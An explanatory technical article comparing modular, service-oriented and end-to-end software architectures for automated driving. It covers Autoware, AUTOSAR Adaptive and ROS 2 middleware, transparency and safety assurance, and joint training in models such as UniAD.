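# Modular service-oriented and end-to-end architectures for automated driving: transparency, maintenance and safety assurance

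## What are modular, service-oriented and end-to-end driving systems?

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that steers, accelerates and brakes a road vehicle for sustained periods. Many times a second, it turns measurements from cameras, radar, lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance) and motion sensors into a planned path, then into commands for the steering, motor and brakes. Engineers arrange the software that does this in two broad ways. In a modular system, each part, or module, does one job, such as detecting objects, and passes a defined result to the next. In an end-to-end system, one learned model, called the end-to-end policy, turns sensor data into a planned path or control commands, and developers train it for that final output. The term "service-oriented" often appears beside "modular", but it describes how engineers package the software as running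 programs and connect them.

### A pedestrian steps into the road

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) along a city street when a pedestrian steps off the kerb 30 metres ahead. Autoware, an open-source driving system that TIER IV first developed and the Autoware Foundation now maintains, illustrates how a modular system would handle this scene. Ishii (2026), in *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, describes Autoware as a pipeline whose modules exchange messages through ROS 2 (Robot Operating System 2), a common form of middleware (software that carries messages between programs).

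First, the cameras return pixels and the lidar returns clouds of distance points. This data is not yet labeled with objects such as "person". Alongside sensing, a localization module matches the measurements against a prior map to work out where the car is. In *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026) count localization as a standard layer of the classical design.

Perception turns pixels and points into a list of objects. For each object, the Autoware Foundation's interface documentation specifies a probability that it exists, a class with a confidence value, a position, velocity and acceleration, and a shape. The pedestrian's entry might hold a 0.95 probability of existence, the class "pedestrian", a position three metres to the side of the car's path and a speed of 1.5 m/s towards it. Tracking then links successive detections into one continuing object.

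The prediction module takes the tracked objects and a lane-level map and returns the objects with predicted paths attached, according to the Autoware Foundation's *map based prediction*. Here, the most likely path runs straight across the road.

The planning module for this case, documented in the Autoware Foundation's *Run Out*, projects the four corners of the car along its planned trajectory and the pedestrian's outline along the predicted path, then computes when each will occupy the place where the two cross. At 1.5 m/s the pedestrian is in the car's way from about 2 to 3.5 seconds from now. The car gets there after 3 seconds, so the intervals overlap and the module registers a collision. With the default settings, it starts a slowdown once the collision has persisted for 0.1 seconds, and after 0.5 seconds it inserts a stop point two metres short of the predicted impact. Even if the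 car held its speed through that half-second, it would be 23 metres from the stop point and would need to brake at about 2.2 m/s², well under the 5 m/s² above which the module reports an error. By default, the module also ignores a predicted collision if the car would reach the crossing point first and could not stop before it at 5 m/s². An engineer who dislikes this rule can find it in the module and change the number.

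Control receives the trajectory as a series of waypoints, each with a position, heading and speed. One controller computes the steering angle and another the acceleration, by default every 0.03 seconds. In Ishii's simulated runs on a map of Shinjuku, the car came within roughly 0.2 to 0.4 metres of its waypoints. That error is small compared with the two-metre buffer, but following a trajectory is easier in a simulator than on a wet road.

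The messages between stages also limit what later stages can take into account. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving*, describe a street with clear road ahead, a school on the right and a school bus waiting on the left, just as lessons end. A careful driver slows down because children may come out between parked cars. On a map of free space, the street looks much like an open motorway lane, so a planner that receives only free space and a list of visible objects lacks the information that would make it slow down.

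### The same scene through one network

*AutoE2E* (2026), an open model from the Autoware Foundation's Robotaxi Working Group, is an example of an end-to-end policy. At each step, the network receives images from six cameras, for the present and seven earlier moments half a second apart, plus one sharper front image. It also receives the map and chosen route, drawn as grids, and the car's motion over the past 6.4 seconds. It outputs an acceleration and a path curvature for each tenth of a second over the next 6.4 seconds.

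The network has no entry for a pedestrian between its input and output. It converts the camera images into a top-down grid of 300 by 200 cells, each 0.6 metres wide and holding 256 numbers. The pedestrian affects the numbers in a few cells, but nobody has assigned any of the 256 a meaning such as "pedestrian" or "walking left". Engineers call this a latent representation. For each future step, the planner part of the network samples 16 points on the grid and produces the next acceleration and curvature. A motion formula then turns these into a path. The new speed at each step is the old speed plus the acceleration times 0.1 seconds, and it cannot fall below zero. If the network responds to the pedestrian, it outputs a series of negative accelerations. A steady −2.2 m/s² would stop the car after about 45 of the 64 steps, the same stop that the modular planner reached by comparing time intervals.

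It is unknown whether the model would stop. Its developers tested it on recorded drives, where its planned path differed from the human driver's by an average of 0.745 metres over three seconds. This test was open-loop, meaning the model's output never moved a car, and an average over ordinary driving is weak evidence of how the model would behave in a rare emergency. The developers state that the model has not yet demonstrated validated closed-loop driving.

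Some end-to-end policies also output text. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a vision-language-action model from NVIDIA, takes in images and text and produces a trajectory together with a written chain of reasoning. For this scene, the text might explicitly mention the pedestrian.

### Modular does not mean service-oriented

A service is a module that offers its function over a network, where other software can find and use it while the system runs. Autoware's prediction module runs as a ROS 2 node, a program unit that exchanges messages with others over named channels called topics. The module that stopped for the pedestrian is instead a plugin, which the Autoware Foundation's *Motion Velocity Planner* loads inside a larger planning node. It has one job and defined inputs but cannot run by itself. A modular system can therefore contain many services, few or none. Autoware-type systems have many. *A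 Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Design Space Exploration in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports around 80 connected nodes in a typical driving scenario, and about 30 nodes and more than 50 major topics in automated valet parking.

AV2, a small vehicle project, divides its code into parts that its developers can test in isolation, but AV2's *Architecture* describes the whole system as a single-process Python application. By contrast, Open AD Kit splits Autoware into independent microservices for sensing, perception and other functions, according to the Autoware Foundation's *Components*.

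Learned models can also take either form. Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, describes an early example, ALVINN, a 1989 network with 29 hidden units that turned a coarse camera image and laser ranges directly into a steering direction. A modern counterpart is the VAD model, which the Autoware Foundation's *autoware_tensorrt_vad* wraps as a ROS 2 component. The component subscribes to six camera images and the car's motion, and publishes a trajectory in the same message format as other Autoware planners. It connects to the network like any other component, although it replaces localization, perception and planning.

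| | Runs as one program | Runs as a service or services |
|---|---|---|
| Separate modules | AV2: distinct parts inside one Python process | Autoware in Open AD Kit: each component deployed independently |
| One learned model | ALVINN (1989): camera and laser data in, steering direction out | VAD on ROS 2: six cameras in, standard trajectory message out |

Developers can split a single trained network into separate software modules without retraining it. *An Open-Source Modular Benchmark for Diffusion-Based Motion Planning in Closed-Loop Autonomous Driving* (2026) splits a learned Autoware planner that ran as one block into separately executable pieces and compares the outputs. For individual pieces, the difference stayed below 0.00001. The split made the planner easier to reconfigure while it ran, but the pieces still pass a latent representation between them. So a buyer cannot infer from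 a carmaker's move to service-oriented software how much of the driving one network does.

### From separate modules to a single network

Developers can train more or less of a driving system as a single unit. Ullrich and colleagues describe a range from the classical modular system to the plain end-to-end policy, and they compare the many designs in between by what passes across their internal interfaces.

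At the modular end of the spectrum, modules exchange quantities that people can read, such as bounding boxes, speeds and paths. Individual modules may still be neural networks. For example, Autoware's optional Diffusion Planner is a learned model that takes tracked objects, the map, the route and traffic-light states, and returns candidate trajectories. It can be used without changing the modules around it.

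Other developers go further and join some of the stages, either by letting prediction and planning influence each other or by making the chain from prediction to control differentiable. With a differentiable chain, training can use errors in the final result to adjust the earlier stages. Many of these designs still pass readable trajectories from one stage to the next.

Modular end-to-end models keep recognisable stages but train them together. UniAD (2023) has parts for mapping, tracking, motion forecasting, occupancy and planning, connected by queries. A query is a learned list of numbers that represents something, such as one road user, and gathers information about it from the rest of the network. Ullrich and colleagues classify these interfaces as hybrid because what each query represents is known, but the information it gathers is latent.

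The most fully end-to-end systems use a single network with no detection or prediction stage. The Autoware Foundation's *Autonomous driving stack architecture* describes this design as one step on the project's roadmap, and warns that such a network is hard to debug and validate because it represents the scene only in its feature space. Autoware 2.0.0 still starts the rule-based system by default.

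The boundaries between these categories are loose. The Autoware Foundation calls VAD monolithic, while Ullrich and colleagues classify it as modular end-to-end planning. Both descriptions are reasonable, because VAD is one network but also outputs predicted objects and map elements that a person can inspect. *AutoE2E* is also hard to classify. Its data flows from camera to path through one network, but its developers froze a camera part that others had trained for perception, and trained only about 1.45 million of its 79.9 million parameters. "End-to-end" can refer to the data flow, the training, or both.

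### Transparency, auditability, maintainability, safety assurance

Arguments about these designs often treat four properties as one. Suppose the car in the scene brakes late and hits the pedestrian.

Transparency is how well a person can tell from a system's internal data what it detected and how that led to its action. In a modular pipeline, an engineer can check whether a pedestrian appeared in the object list and what path the prediction module assigned to them. Vision-language-action models can also explain their actions in writing, but *AutoE2E* argues that such a reasoning trace helps only if someone has shown that it corresponds to the action taken, and that most work on these models assumes this without checking.

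Auditability is the ability of someone outside the development team, such as an accident investigator, to reconstruct an event from stored records and compare it with a rule or a claim. It depends on logs, software versions and access as much as on architecture. A pipeline with readable messages is transparent, but it is hard to audit if it does not save them. *AutoE2E* is opaque but deterministic, producing one trajectory for each input. An investigator with the recorded inputs and the exact model could therefore rerun the moment before a crash and see which trajectory the model planned, but would not learn why it planned that trajectory.

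Maintainability is how easy it is to change one part of a system and show that the rest still works. The Autoware Foundation's *Autoware concepts* gives the standard argument for modules, which is that a developer can swap the object detector for one that specialises in construction cones while tracking, planning and control keep working as before. The message format guarantees that the new detector will connect, but the planner's margins may not suit the new detector's mistakes.

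Safety assurance is the evidence and argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Ullrich and colleagues see an advantage for services here, because fixed interfaces let engineers secure each service independently and update it without securing the whole system again, as long as it meets its specification. They add that this approach reaches its limits as modules come to depend on each other in both directions. None of the other three properties amounts to assurance, since an investigator may be able to explain a collision fully even if the system was too unsafe to deploy.

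### When there is no driver to catch the error

How much assurance a system needs depends on what the human still does. The usual scale comes from SAE International's standard *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which defines six levels of driving automation.

| Level | Name | Division of work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | The person drives |
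| 1 | Driver assistance | The system steers or controls speed; the person does the rest |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | The system does both; the person watches and intervenes |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | The system drives under limited conditions; the person takes over on request |
| 4 | High driving automation | The system drives under limited conditions; nobody has to take over |
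| 5 | Full driving automation | The system drives under all conditions |

The "limited conditions" are the system's operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other circumstances in which the developer intends it to work. If a Level 4 taxi's ODD includes rain at night, the evidence has to cover pedestrians who step out in rain at night. The levels do not specify an architecture, and commercial labels make the boundaries between them less clear. Nebot and Berrio Perez use "L2++" for systems that can perform the whole driving task on a city trip while the driver remains responsible and must be ready to take control instantly. SAE has no such level, and under its division of work between driver and system, these cars are at Level 2.

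A driving system must be much more reliable if no driver is there to catch its errors. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system misses one in 10,000 pedestrians who step into the road, and an attentive driver catches 99 of every 100 misses. Together they fail once in a million encounters. Without the driver, the system has to reach one in a million by itself, a hundredfold improvement, and its developer needs far more test encounters to demonstrate it. Real drivers lose attention, so the true gap may be smaller. Ullrich and colleagues make the same distinction for traffic-sign recognition, which today mostly shows the driver a symbol that the driver can disregard. They argue that once the system acts on its own reading, either it must make no errors or a monitoring component must detect them and intervene in time.

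On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). According to UN News (2026), the system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver, the manufacturer must demonstrate this through simulation, track tests and real-world trials, and the vehicle must store safety-relevant data. A parallel proposal for a global technical regulation requires a safety case for the entire driving task (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). A developer with 80 separately tested nodes therefore still has to use evidence about the parts to argue that the whole car behaves safely.

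## How do AUTOSAR Adaptive and ROS 2 connect the parts of a driving system?

A car's software runs on many small computers, the electronic control units (ECUs), and automated driving needs several of them to exchange data quickly. According to Yu and Xiao (2022) in *The Digital Foundation Platform*, a vehicle can have up to 150 ECUs, each with a dedicated chip for one function. In traditional, signal-oriented software, engineers specify in advance which unit sends which value to which receivers, using a table called the communication matrix. All units share this table and exchange the values on a fixed schedule over simple cables such as the Controller Area Network (CAN). Engineers can therefore work out the software's timing before the car leaves the factory, which is a large advantage for brakes and steering.

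### Adding city streets to a highway system

The disadvantage appears when the manufacturer wants to change what the car can do. *Modern Middlewares for Automated Vehicles* (Klüner, Molz and colleagues, 2024) describes a car that drives itself on highways and can also park itself. Its automation ECU runs perception and planning and is connected directly to long-range cameras with a narrow view. The drive-train ECU carries out the planned trajectory. The parking ECU has its own short-range cameras and ultrasonic sensors, and a fourth ECU runs the driver's displays. The manufacturer now wants the car to drive in cities as well.

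City driving requires a view of the kerb beside the car, and the cameras that provide it belong to the parking ECU. CAN cannot carry their images. A one-megapixel camera with 8 bits per pixel and 30 images per second produces 240 megabits per second, while classic CAN carries at most one. Engineers would need new cables or a gateway between the separate networks. Software that also handles crosswalks may not fit on the automation ECU, because the manufacturer chose a processor just large enough for highway driving. A larger or additional unit would mean more wiring and a revised communication matrix. Klüner and colleagues judge such a change to a finished car highly impractical and prohibitively expensive. They also credit the old design with giving each function its own processor, so that functions do not compete for computing time.

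In the second version of the car, a few powerful computers linked by automotive Ethernet each run several applications. Every camera publishes its images on a topic. The city-driving application runs on spare capacity, subscribes to the parking cameras' topics and publishes trajectories on the existing control topic, so the drive-train software does not change. This works only if the manufacturer paid for spare capacity at the start. Applications now compete for the processor and the network, and full operating systems on Ethernet give attackers more ways in.

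Klüner and colleagues distinguish communication middleware, which only carries messages, from architecture platforms, which also manage how applications start, run and change. They do so because exchanging messages does not install a new application or reserve memory for it. The two architecture platforms they examine are AUTOSAR Adaptive and ROS 2.

### AUTOSAR Adaptive

AUTOSAR is a partnership of carmakers and suppliers that writes common standards for vehicle software. Its Classic Platform covers signal-oriented electronic control units (ECUs). Its Adaptive Platform, first published in March 2017, is for the powerful computers that automated driving needs, according to AUTOSAR's *Explanation of Adaptive Platform Design* (2024). Engineers compile all the software and configuration for a Classic ECU into one block that runs on a fixed schedule. Yu and Xiao explain that an Adaptive application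 is a separate process under an operating system such as Linux or QNX and loads its configuration from a file when it starts. Engineers can therefore replace one application without rebuilding the others.

Applications connect through service interfaces, which are typed descriptions of what a service offers. An object detector's interface, for example, might contain an event that sends the object list to every subscriber after each camera image. It might also contain a method, such as a self-test, that another program calls to get a result. A field is a shared value, such as the detector's current range, that other programs can read, set and follow as it changes.

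SOME/IP (Scalable service-Oriented MiddlewarE over IP) carries these elements over the network. AUTOSAR designed it for the tight memory and processor budgets of car electronics. A sender can transmit an event at regular intervals, whenever a value changes, or only when the change exceeds a set threshold. A discovery extension sends short messages to all machines on the network at once, so that programs can find out which services are running and where. The tracker therefore needs no built-in address for the detector, and engineers can move the detector to another computer without changing the tracker.

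The main alternative to SOME/IP is the Data Distribution Service (DDS), a general standard from the Object Management Group. A DDS program publishes to a topic without having to identify its receivers. During discovery, programs first find each other, then exchange details of what they publish and subscribe to. Engineers can also fix the connections in advance, which makes the system less flexible but its startup quicker and more controlled. The Adaptive Platform gained full support for DDS with release 18-10, according to *AUTOSAR Releases Latest Version of Adaptive Platform* (2018) from RTI, a company that sells DDS software. In 2025 AUTOSAR brought DDS to the Classic Platform too. Klüner and colleagues consider DDS the most complete and proven of the communication middlewares they compare. SOME/IP has fewer delivery settings and no encryption of its own, so the Adaptive Platform adds security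 in a layer above it.

The rest of the Adaptive Platform manages the applications. State Management selects which group of functions should run, for instance during startup or shutdown. Execution Management then starts and stops the corresponding processes and allocates computing resources to them. Update and Configuration Management installs, updates and removes software packages and keeps a local register of them, much like a Linux package manager. It allows carmakers to send new functions over the air. AUTOSAR's designers also ask for "planned dynamics", meaning that engineers should work out permitted changes in advance instead of leaving the software to determine them while the car is driving.

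Older units running AUTOSAR Classic remain in the car. In Yu and Xiao's example layout, a central computer runs the Adaptive Platform while chassis and driver-assistance functions stay on Classic. Adaptive includes a component that translates between service messages and CAN signals. In the pedestrian scene, a planner on the Adaptive side would produce the stopping trajectory, and a Classic ECU would apply the brakes.

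### ROS 2

ROS 2 comes from robotics, where it is the usual choice, and its nodes behave much like services. They publish continuous data, such as object lists, on topics. A node that needs a single response calls a service on another node. Longer tasks use actions, which also report progress. For example, a parking action could report the remaining distance until the car is in the bay. ROS 2 normally uses DDS for this communication, and developers can replace one DDS implementation with another.

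Quality-of-service settings control how the middleware handles each stream of messages. "Reliable" delivery resends lost messages, which adds traffic. "Best effort" delivery does not resend them, which suits lidar data because a new scan arrives a fraction of a second later. Other settings determine how many past messages the middleware keeps. A subscriber that requests reliable delivery cannot connect to a publisher that offers only best effort, even if both use the same topic and message type.

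Some nodes need preparation before they can work. A camera driver has to open the device and load its calibration, and a neural network has to load its weights. ROS 2 offers lifecycle nodes for this purpose, with four main states: unconfigured, inactive, active and finalized. A central controller can keep the planner inactive until localization and perception are active. It can also free resources by deactivating a node that the car does not currently need. Launch files list the nodes of a system and start them together.

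ROS 2 also includes a recording tool, rosbag, which saves the messages on chosen topics and plays them back later. An engineer investigating the late braking in the pedestrian scene could replay the recorded object list into a corrected planner and compare its trajectory with the original. The replay is open-loop, though, so the corrected planner cannot change how the recorded car and pedestrian move.

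Open Robotics released the current version of ROS 2, Lyrical Luth, in May 2026 and will support it until May 2031, according to *ROS 2 Lyrical Luth Released!*. Nodes can now pass data stored on a graphics processor without copying it to main memory and back, which matters for learned perception. The next version is due in May 2027.

### Timing, certification and licences

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the planning node from the pedestrian scene has one thread and four waiting tasks, each of which takes 20 milliseconds. The standard ROS 2 scheduler, or executor, works through waiting tasks in turn without regard to urgency. If the message about the pedestrian comes last, it waits 60 milliseconds. A car at 10 metres per second covers 0.6 metres in that time, almost a third of the two-metre stopping margin. Klüner and colleagues identify this as a weakness of ROS 2, because urgent tasks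 can wait behind unimportant ones and engineers struggle to calculate the longest possible delay. An executor for small embedded computers, from the micro-ROS project, avoids much of this problem by running tasks in a fixed order. Lyrical Luth adds a new executor that uses 10 to 15 per cent less processor time than the standard ones, according to Open Robotics. The lower load makes long waits rarer but does not set an upper limit on them.

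On paper, AUTOSAR Adaptive offers more predictable execution than ROS 2. In the 2023 release that Klüner and colleagues describe, an application can run in fixed cycles, so that the same internal state and input produce the same output before a deadline. Menard and colleagues, whom they cite, argue that this mechanism does not make the whole system deterministic. One possible reason is that a repeatable process can still receive messages from two other processes in a different order from one run to the next. Congestion and lost packets on Ethernet add further uncertainty. Klüner and colleagues rate communication on both platforms as "soft" real-time, which means that messages usually arrive on time but without a guarantee.

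One remedy is to fix the times at which programs exchange data. Under logical execution time, a program reads its inputs at the start of a set interval and releases its result at the end, however quickly it finished. A planner with a 100-millisecond interval releases its result after 100 milliseconds, whether the calculation took 40 or 90. The car reacts a little later on average, but the order of events becomes predictable. *AUTOtech.agil* (van Kempen, Lampe and colleagues, 2023) reports that AUTOSAR has adopted a version of this method that spans several computers, for both Classic and Adaptive.

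Certification follows ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road-vehicle electronics, which grades requirements from ASIL A to the strictest, ASIL D. The certificates reported so far for Adaptive products reach ASIL B. The testing body TÜV SÜD certified the RTA-VRTE platform from the supplier ETAS at that level, according to MarkLines' *ETAS’ AUTOSAR Adaptive stack, RTA-VRTE receives ISO 26262 ASIL-B certification*. Qorix announced the same level for its own platform and described itself as one of few companies to hold such a certificate, according to Automotive World's *TUV certified Qorix is one of the few providers*. The company's announcement adds that the certificate applies to its configuration and deployment tools, which is narrower than its headline suggests. Apex.AI sells Apex.OS, a proprietary variant of ROS 2 with ASIL D certification, as Klüner and colleagues report, but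 that certificate does not cover the free version of ROS 2. None of these certificates covers the detector or planner that runs on the platform.

ROS 2 is free and open source. According to AUTOSAR, anyone can download its specifications for information, but commercial use requires a partnership. The specifications describe what each part of the platform must offer and leave the code to vendors, who sell it to carmakers. AUTOSAR has begun to change this with a code base that its partners write together and release every quarter. AUTOSAR's *Common Adaptive Platform Implementation* describes this code as "certification-ready", which refers to its documentation and doesn't mean the code is certified. In June 2026, iSOFT became the first Chinese company to contribute a baseline to it, according to Gasgoo's *iSOFT Infrastructure Software Becomes First Chinese Company to Contribute AUTOSAR CAPI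 Baseline* (2026).

| | AUTOSAR Adaptive | ROS 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical use | Production cars | Research, prototypes, robots |
| Timing | Fixed cycles and deadlines available; no full guarantee across programs | Standard executors give no fixed upper limit on delay |
| Software updates | Part of the platform | Developers add their own |
| Safety certificates | Commercial products up to ASIL B | Apex.OS, a commercial variant, at ASIL D |
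| Licence | Partnership needed for commercial use | Free and open source |
| Recent release | R25-11, November 2025 | Lyrical Luth, May 2026 |

AUTOSAR issues a release each year and scheduled the presentation of the next one for 3 December 2026, according to its *Release Event R26-11*. AUTOSAR's *Adaptive Platform Release Overview* (2025) says that R24-11 was declared a stabilization release in response to market demand for application interfaces that stay the same from year to year, and that R25-11 resolved the remaining issues. The overview still lists the standard interface for graphics processors and other accelerators, which learned detectors rely on, as a draft, so AUTOSAR may change it without keeping older software compatible.

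Klüner and colleagues see ROS 2 and AUTOSAR Adaptive as suited to different stages of development. ROS 2 has visualization tools, ready-made packages and a large community, which make it quick to try new ideas, while Adaptive has the update, resource and state management that a production car needs. This division seems broadly right, although Apex.OS doesn't fit it neatly and a project can use both platforms.

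### An orchestrator that connects services while the car runs

Two DDS programs connect automatically when they use the same topic with compatible settings, and no component holds an overall plan of which programs should work together. Two German research projects took a different approach. UNICARagil ran from 2018 to 2023 with eight universities and nine companies. It excluded carmakers and large direct suppliers so that the team could start without inherited technology, and it demonstrated four driverless prototypes in May 2023. Its successor, AUTOtech.agil, received about 25 million euros for three years and brought in industry partners including Mercedes-Benz, Bosch and ZF.

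In the projects' architecture, ASOA (Automotive Service-oriented Software Architecture), each service lists the data it needs, called requirements, and the data it supplies, called guarantees. A planner might require an object list and a position, and guarantee a trajectory. When the system starts, the services are not connected, and none contains information about the rest of the car. A central program, the orchestrator, links guarantees to requirements according to the current operating mode. When the car leaves the highway and begins to park, the orchestrator can pause the long-range detector to free computing time, start the short-range one and connect its object list to the parking planner.

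A central orchestrator makes the current connections easier to inspect because one program sets them all, but everything else then depends on that program. In 2023, van Kempen and colleagues reported that the orchestrator still switched modes through a state machine, whose limits the project hoped to overcome by determining the necessary transitions automatically. Timing was only "semi-deterministic" because the operating system, DDS and the network all added variation.

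Services in UNICARagil sent information about quality along with their data. AUTOtech.agil planned to extend this by attaching a quality vector to every output, a set of scores in which the service rates its own current performance. For localization, the vector would include accuracy, integrity (how far the position can be trusted) and signs of sensor failure. A position service between tall buildings, where satellite signals bounce off walls, could thus send its best estimate with a warning that the error may be large. Perception would combine the vectors of several sensors into one, and the orchestrator could take the scores into account when choosing which services to run.

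### Installing a new camera detector

Suppose a supplier has built a better pedestrian detector for the city car. The steps below combine AUTOtech.agil's development process with the functions of AUTOSAR Adaptive.

1. The developers build the detector against the project's shared message definitions, which are files that both people and programs can read. The new detector therefore publishes the same type of object list as the old one. A server compiles the code after every change and stores the result in a registry of "unverified" services.
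2. A test system runs the detector in simulation together with the tracking, prediction and planning services, over scenarios that engineers defined beforehand. Combinations that pass move to a second registry, from which the team can take them for road tests and further safety checks.
3. The carmaker sends the approved detector to the car as a software package. Update and Configuration Management installs it and enters it in the local register.
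4. With the car parked, State Management switches the detection functions to a new state. Execution Management stops the old detector, checks that the new one comes from a trusted source and starts it with its allotted resources.
5. The detector subscribes to the camera images. It then announces its object-list service on the network through service discovery.
6. The tracking service finds the announcement, subscribes and receives its first object list. Communication Management checks that each value has the right type and lies within the allowed range.

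On ROS 2, the team has to replace step 3 with its own update tool, since the platform has none. An engineer then adds the new node to the launch file, configures it, deactivates the old node and activates the new one. If both nodes were active on the same topic, the tracker would receive two object lists for every image. In ASOA, the orchestrator would take over steps 5 and 6 and connect the detector's guarantee to the tracker's requirement.

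### A correct message with the wrong meaning

After step 6, the connection works, but the middleware has checked only the form of the data. For example, the new detector might report a pedestrian 12 metres ahead of the rear axle, while the planner expects distances from the front bumper. The number has the right type and a plausible value, but if the axle is 3.7 metres behind the bumper, the pedestrian is only 8.3 metres from the bumper. A planner that aims to stop two metres short of the pedestrian would choose a point 10 metres ahead, which is beyond them. AUTOtech.agil reduces this risk by storing coordinate frames in the same shared definitions as the messages, provided that every developer uses them correctly.

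Error patterns are harder to write into a definition. Suppose the old and new detectors both process ten images per second and both miss a pedestrian in 1 per cent of them. The old one misses single images, and the tracker bridges each gap of a tenth of a second. The new one misses ten in a row whenever someone crouches, so a car at 36 km/h travels 10 metres without any report of the person. Format checks don't test how the planner copes with this, and an object list without the pedestrian still passes them because its format is valid.

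A quality vector can help if the detector's estimate of its own quality is accurate. In fog, a falling score could lead the orchestrator to rely more on radar. But a network that confidently classifies a crouching person as a bollard would send a good score with the wrong object. Klüner and colleagues report a related warning that, in systems with several deep-learning components, each component's poor output can degrade the next. Van Kempen and colleagues use the label "unverified" in step 1 because a service that builds without errors may still produce the wrong output alongside other services, and combinations can behave in ways that nobody predicted from the parts. They propose testing services together in simulation, which they present as one step in a longer validation process and not as a complete safety assurance framework.

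## What does an end-to-end policy gain by removing fixed interfaces?

As the school bus example showed, a planner can react only to what its input messages contain. *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the UniAD model, attributes three faults to modular driving systems: information is lost between modules, errors accumulate along the chain, and each module is trained for its own goal instead of for good driving. Developers of end-to-end policies hope to remove all three by training the whole chain together, but experiments so far only partly support this.

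### Lost information, growing errors and mismatched goals

Suppose the pedestrian from the earlier scene is standing on the kerb, looking at a phone. A typical detector outputs only a bounding box and a class label, as Kapse notes, so it produces the same entry for this person as for one who has looked up and seen the car. A human driver would treat the two differently. Engineers could add a field for gaze, but they would have to guess which details the planner will need, then change the message format for every module that reads it.

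Errors add up because each module treats its input as correct. Suppose the tracker in the earlier scene reports the pedestrian's speed as 0.8 m/s instead of 1.5. The prediction module then expects the pedestrian to reach the car's path after 3.75 seconds, but the car, which is 4.5 metres long, will have cleared the crossing point by about 3.5 seconds. The planner finds no overlap and drives on, although the real pedestrian is already in the way when the car arrives. Prediction and planning both worked correctly, but they used a wrong speed. Sending the uncertainty of the speed along with the estimate would reduce this risk, so the fault is partly that the interface omits this information.

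A better message format does not help when the modules are optimised for the wrong objectives. Engineers usually judge a detector by how many objects it finds and how precisely it places them, so a parked car 60 metres behind can count as much as a pedestrian ahead. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) instead scored detectors by how much their errors changed a planner's behaviour. Non-experts agreed with this score significantly more often than with the standard detection metrics. However, *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) points out that such scores can change with the planner, so the best detector for one planner may not be the best for another. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, describe a similar mismatch between prediction and planning, where prediction modules may produce forecasts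 that the planner cannot use effectively.

### One loss per module or one for the whole chain

A neural network learns by reducing its loss, a number that measures its error on training examples. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes with each of the network's parameters, and training moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. With separate training, each module has its own loss and its own parameters θ:

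minimise L_det(θ_det), then L_pred(θ_pred), then L_plan(θ_plan)

Joint training minimises a single sum over all the parameters at once:

L = L_plan + λ_det · L_det + λ_pred · L_pred

The detection and prediction losses are now auxiliary losses with weights λ. Kapse gives a two-part version, L = L_perception + β · L_planning, from a planner that Uber's research group published in 2019. The planning loss is lower when the network assigns a low cost to the path the human drove and higher costs to randomly sampled paths.

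The change is easiest to see in the detector. With separate training, its gradient is ∂L_det/∂θ_det. With joint training, it is

λ_det · ∂L_det/∂θ_det + (∂L_plan/∂z) · (∂z/∂θ_det)

where z is whatever the detector passes on. Suppose the detector places both the parked car behind and the pedestrian ahead 0.2 metres from their true positions. The first term corrects both errors equally. The second term is zero for the parked car, because moving it slightly does not change the planned path, but not for the pedestrian. Joint training therefore concentrates the detector's learning on errors that affect the driving. In their survey, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, name this joint optimisation of features for perception and planning as the advantage over modular pipelines.

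The second term exists only if every step between the detector and the planner is differentiable. A rule that deletes all objects below 50 per cent confidence blocks it, which is one reason modular end-to-end models pass latent representations between their stages. If the λ weights are very large, the planning loss hardly influences the detector, and if they are very small, the detector may stop producing usable boxes.

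In imitation learning, L_plan measures the distance from the path a human drove, which is only a substitute for good driving. As a result, according to Kapse, a small steering error takes the car to a position that no human driver in the training data occupied, where the model performs worse and makes a larger error. Joint training may reduce the errors that build up from module to module, but it doesn't prevent errors from building up over time.

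Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a common remedy, a second training stage in which reinforcement learning rewards the policy for safe and smooth driving, often in simulation. *Lao Siji* (2026) tested closed-loop training on openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. Over 433 simulated scenes, five rounds raised the score by 0.142 compared with training on recorded data alone. Most of the gain was in steering and came from the first two rounds. The number of scenes with a front collision stayed between 12 and 18 because braking still relied on the original model's estimate of the car ahead and a hand-written rule. The training gave the policy no target for deceleration, so the experiment did not test whether the policy could learn to brake.

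### How UniAD connects its stages

UniAD, a modular end-to-end model from 2023, replaces fixed interfaces with latent vectors called queries. It first combines the images from all cameras into a top-down grid of latent numbers. In the tracking stage, a mechanism called attention compares each query with the grid's cells and gives it a weighted mix of those that match. Some queries detect new road users, and others follow those already detected. When the pedestrian steps off the kerb, one query comes to represent them. The network can decode this query into a box for an engineer to inspect, but it passes the query itself to later stages, and the query may also contain traces of posture or gaze.

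A mapping stage produces similar queries for lanes, dividers, crossings and the drivable area. The motion stage then gives each road user several queries, one for each way they might move. These collect information from the other road users, the map and the part of the grid around the point where that road user seems to be heading. The car has its own query in the same exchange, so the pedestrian's forecast can depend on the car. In a classical pipeline, prediction finishes before planning starts. Ullrich and colleagues explain that plans then tend to be passive if the forecasts leave out the car's own plan, and aggressive if the forecasts take it as given.

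An occupancy stage estimates which cells of the grid will be occupied at each future moment. The planner takes the car's query, adds a learned code for the route command (left, right or straight on), consults the grid again and outputs waypoints. When the car drives, though not during training, a conventional optimiser then adjusts these waypoints. It searches for the path with the lowest cost, where

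cost = λ_coord · (distance from the network's path) + λ_obs · (closeness to occupied cells)

UniAD therefore keeps a hand-designed step at its end, and that step reads an occupancy map that people can inspect too.

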